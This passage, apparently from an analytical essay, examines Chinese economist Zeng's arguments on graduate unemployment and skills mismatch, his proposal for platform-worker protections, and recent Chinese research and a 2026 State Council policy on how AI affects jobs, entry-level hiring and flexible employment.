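Poor jobs are another explanation. In *Unemployment Problem of China's Youth*, Zhao and Huang (2010) also called youth unemployment structural, but they described a mismatch between the conditions and nature of jobs and young people's skills and expectations. Changing either side could reduce that mismatch. Firms that badly need workers would be expected to raise wages or improve conditions to attract them. If they do neither and the posts stay empty, the jobs explain the shortage as much as the applicants do. Zeng's appeals to employers in 2010 and 2021 are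 consistent with this view, although most of his proposals are about changing graduates and universities.

Other scholars have emphasized weak demand for graduates. In *关于我国大学生就业难问题的讨论综述*, Yao and Peng (2008), who worked at Zeng's School, reviewed the debate over whether the problem was structural or one of total numbers. *大学生就业市场的矛盾分析与应对* (2010), a journal article from around the time of Zeng's lecture, argued that the main problem was the overall imbalance between supply and demand, above all too little demand. In *Can universities unfreeze China's graduate job market?*, Mosheim (2025) linked weak graduate hiring to the economic slowdown after the pandemic and reported that many observers doubted universities could do much about it.

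The argument that graduates struggle to find work because of weak demand is stronger now than when Zeng gave his lecture, because industries that used to hire many graduates have been shrinking. In *新质生产力背景下大学生高质量充分就业*, Zeng and Mao (2024) acknowledge that internet companies, real estate and finance need fewer people, while newer industries are creating some jobs. A graduate with every skill a bank once wanted can't get a job there if the bank has stopped hiring. Retraining will help only if the newer industries have enough openings. Zeng and Mao therefore propose measures to increase demand, as well as to improve graduates' skills and match them with jobs.

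## Digital technology and AI in Zeng's work

Little is on record about Zeng's views on AI. His fullest known discussion of new technology is the *Global Times* article of March 2023. It appeared three and a half months after the release of ChatGPT but does not mention AI. Zeng argues there that the digital economy is changing the knowledge and skills jobs require faster than universities are responding. He also asks the government to define platform companies' obligations to the flexible workers who depend on them.

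### Courses that lag behind the economy

Zeng attributes changes in what employers want to shifts in product and capital markets. Universities can't avoid some delay in responding, because if one redesigns a four-year degree around a new technology, the first students to take the whole course graduate at least four years later. Zeng explains why there should be a gap but gives no figures for how fast jobs or courses change, so his article doesn't show how large the gap is.

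He wanted broader degree programs partly because fewer people will spend their whole lives in the same occupation. He also thought that bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees should differ more clearly, and that some fields need not offer a bachelor's degree, just as law and medicine do not in the United States. He rejected the claim that the humanities are useless but said their teaching needed reform.

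Zeng does not apply this argument to AI, but it would apply there too. A design student who started a four-year degree in September 2022 chose the subject before ChatGPT came out. By the summer of 2026, when that student graduated, an online retailer was advertising for an "AI visual designer" who could use AI tools to produce images and try out styles, according to the *People's Daily* article *人工智能蓬勃发展，会提供哪些就业机会* (2026).

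Zeng's main remedy is for universities to work backwards from what jobs require, but if AI changes those jobs within a few years, the requirements may be out of date before the first students graduate. Soft skills may stay useful for longer. Yang Zhiming, a former vice-minister of human resources, said in October 2026 that AI would struggle to replace communication, coordination, empathy and responsibility, as Guo (2026) reports in *AI抢饭碗还是造饭碗？*. Zeng had recommended some of the same skills in 2023, though his reason was that service and digital work needed them.

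### What platforms owe their workers

New forms of employment are platform-based and other flexible jobs, often without a standard labor contract. Zeng wrote that most of these jobs in China were in the "wheel economy" (轮子经济) of courier services, food delivery and ride-hailing, or in digital culture, such as gaming, livestreaming and online fiction. Workers move around a lot and often have no formal employment relationship with the company whose app they use. Relatively few have social insurance.

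A national survey in 2023 counted 84 million people in new forms of employment, or 21 percent of all workers and staff, according to Ran Xiaoxing's *平台就业者何以参保* (2026). Ran attributes their exclusion from employees' social insurance to their unclear status. A factory that hires a driver pays into his insurance, but if he delivers meals through an app, it may be unclear whether the platform, a subcontractor or the driver should pay.

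Zeng proposed a national regulation on employment by platform companies (平台企业就业管理条例) that would define their responsibilities to flexible workers and the protections they must provide. He did not say whether riders should count as employees, how much the companies should contribute, or which company would be responsible for a driver who uses more than one app.

Cai Fang, a labor economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, puts more emphasis on changing the insurance system. At a conference in October 2026, he said that China had built its labor rules and social security around the employer, and that they had to adapt as more people worked outside ordinary organizations. Qi (2026) reports in *蔡昉：AI就业冲击尚不明显，提前应对需把握关键窗口期* that he wanted coverage to reach as many workers as possible. This protection would stay with the driver when he switched apps, but someone would still have to pay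 for it. Zeng's regulation could make platforms pay, though they might respond by lowering what they pay per delivery. A government could well need both approaches.

The problem was still unresolved three years after Zeng's article. *New forms of employment set to receive solid govt support* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the government's draft work report in March 2026 promised new policies to bring delivery workers, ride-hailing drivers, livestreamers and other flexible workers into more inclusive social security programs.

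AI may increase the number of people who need such protection. Using Chinese online job advertisements from 2014 to 2024, Liu Hang, Zhang Haotian and Tian Xuan estimate in *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工* that when a company's exposure to AI is one standard deviation higher, the share of flexible jobs in its labor demand is 1.13 percentage points higher. They attribute this to AI making some tasks simpler and more standard, which lets a company replace a full-time employee with a cheaper flexible worker who uses AI. In line with this, the companies advertised fewer full-time jobs and more flexible jobs for people with less education and experience.

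The effect is modest, and not all the flexible jobs that companies advertise are platform work. Still, the finding makes Zeng's proposal relevant in a way he did not claim, because AI could change the terms on which people work even where it does not reduce the number of jobs.

### How AI removes and adds jobs

The substitution effect is the loss of jobs when a technology does people's tasks more cheaply or better. In *如何认识人工智能对就业的影响*, Zhou Xiaoguang gives customer service, data entry and basic copywriting as examples of work that AI is already partly taking over. The creation effect is the gain in jobs from new tasks, lower prices or higher demand.

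Suppose ten translators each translate 100 pages a week. AI doubles their speed, so five people can do the same 1,000 pages. If the agency lowers its prices and orders rise to 1,600 pages, it needs eight translators. It may also hire someone to check the AI's output, which would bring the total to nine. Even with that checker, the agency would need 1,800 pages of orders a week to get back to ten jobs. The number of jobs depends heavily on how much more translation customers buy when it gets cheaper.

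In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*, Cai (2025) warns that AI may create fewer jobs than it destroys, and create them later. Zhang Yun and Yang Weiguo, whose paper Guo summarizes, find that most researchers are pessimistic about the short term and optimistic about the long term. One risk they identify is that workers' skills will not keep up with the new jobs. This is close to Zeng's argument about mismatch, but the conclusion about AI is theirs.

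Recruitment data show both effects. Li Qiang, a vice-president of Zhaopin, said that AI-related hiring had surged since ChatGPT's release, while openings in editing, customer service and visual-interaction work had shrunk, according to Caixin's *AI Drives a Two-Way Shift in China’s Labor Market, Survey Shows* (2026). According to the *People's Daily* article, more than 30 of the 110 new occupations the government has recognized since 2019 are closely related to AI. That figure counts job titles, however, and a new occupation may employ few people.

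In *生成式人工智能与企业劳动力需求结构分化*, He Qin and Li Xinyue (2026) tried to isolate the effect of generative AI on labor demand. They used a difference-in-differences design and Chinese job advertisements from 2022 and 2023 to compare how demand changed after ChatGPT's release in jobs that the technology affected to different degrees. Demand fell much more in routine occupations than in non-routine ones. Most of the effect was in office and other mental work, including some non-routine jobs in analyzing and processing information. It was also stronger for posts that required no experience.

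This last result matters most for graduates, who often depend on such jobs to start a career. Better courses cannot restore entry-level vacancies that AI has removed, so the finding supports the view that the problem is partly a shortage of jobs as well as the mismatch that Zeng emphasizes.

### Does AI make mismatch worse?

In *How is AI reshaping the employment market?* (2025), Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, and Li Qiang of Zhaopin found that mismatch was not growing most where new technology has the greatest effect. We would expect that pattern if technology changes jobs faster than courses change.

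In about 40 to 45 percent of the applications in Zhang and Li's sample, the applicant had more education than the job required or had studied an unrelated field. They do not give the sample's size, but the study of 1.62 million pairings that Zhang's school and Zhaopin published the same year may well be part of the same research.

They then compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In occupations highly exposed to AI, such as research and development, data analysis and content creation, a smaller share of applicants sought jobs below their level of education. Educational mismatch also fell among those close to being hired, but it got worse in the labor market as a whole.

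Zhang and Li suggest that AI helped employers describe jobs more precisely. Advertisements in the exposed occupations listed more tasks and skills after ChatGPT's release, which may have discouraged unsuitable applicants. The skills also became more complex, and companies redesigned jobs to include AI tools. The suggestion that AI made job descriptions more precise fits Zeng's advice to employers about writing them clearly.

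But less mismatch does not always mean that applicants are better off. If a publisher that used to ask for a bachelor's degree now asks for a master's, an applicant with a master's degree goes from overqualified to matched, although neither her education nor her chance of getting a job has improved. Zhang and Li found that these occupations attracted more applications and that employers replied to a smaller share of them. A mismatch measure based on people who nearly got a job leaves out the applicants who did not get that far.

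The timing also makes it hard to be sure that AI caused the change. China lifted most of its pandemic controls in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and hiring may have recovered differently in research than in restaurants. The exposure measure is limited too, because exposure normally describes how much of an occupation's work AI could affect, not how much companies use it. In a review of the research, *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, Li Lixing and Wang Anqi of Peking University (2026) call for better measures of actual adoption.

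Cai's diagnosis is closer to Zeng's. In *Skills and creativity at a premium in era of AI* (2026), an interview published in June, he described structural imbalance as the main problem in China's job market. At the October conference he said that AI's effects on jobs did not yet appear in aggregate figures in China or elsewhere, though hiring data showed signs of them. He worried most about young people, whose entry-level skills are losing value, and older workers, who may find the technology harder to learn.

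In *防止出现人工智能的“经济奇点”*, an article from November, Cai (2026) argued that existing mismatches were becoming more severe as AI spread. He estimated the number of jobs lost each year from two official figures:

jobs lost = new urban jobs − net increase in urban employment

If towns and cities added 12 million new jobs but total urban employment rose by a hypothetical 4 million, the estimated loss would be 8 million jobs. Cai found that the number of new jobs had been fairly stable for more than ten years, while losses had grown. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, and he attributes the losses to changes in industry as well as automation. The trend shows that the labor market was already under strain, but it reveals little about how much AI has added to that strain.

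Cai and Zeng both want to change education, but Cai's criticism goes further. Zeng complains that universities respond too slowly to employers. Cai thinks traditional education concentrates on abilities such as calculation and analysis, in which AI competes with people and is improving faster. A university could therefore catch up with today's job requirements and still train students for work that AI will soon do. Cai recommends that education first teach people to use AI, as a stopgap, and then develop skills that complement it. He doubts that even this will provide enough jobs for everyone, so he also wants policy to support services for which demand can grow a great deal.

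### The State Council's opinion on AI and jobs

In October 2026 the State Council's General Office issued a policy document, called an opinion, on adapting to AI in ways that support employment. It has 18 main tasks in six areas, according to Guo. They include creating more jobs through AI, developing new AI-related occupations and improving workers' digital skills and employability. A special training program will cover graduates and other young people, rural migrant workers and the unemployed. Yicai reported that the government also plans a system for assessing the risks AI applications pose to employment.

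The emphasis on employability is the clearest similarity to Zeng's work, since in 2010 he called for a national strategy to improve it. The risk assessments partly resemble his 2020 proposal for a national platform that would publish the outlook for different occupations, because both would warn people earlier about where jobs are disappearing. His proposal on platform workers has a closer counterpart in the March work report.

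None of this shows that Zeng influenced the opinion. Employability is a standard term that the ILO also uses, and many Chinese economists recommend training and better forecasts. The opinion also aims to slow the replacement of workers by AI, which is not an aim of Zeng's 2023 article. In a commentary in *China Education Daily*, *有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), another Renmin professor suggests that companies could do this by reassigning tasks instead of dismissing large numbers of people, warning affected workers in advance and helping them move to other jobs. The professor also asks universities to narrow the gap between what they teach and what the market needs, as Zeng did. For that purpose, the government's risk assessments would have to cover several years ahead, since a warning in a student's final year is too late to change the degree.
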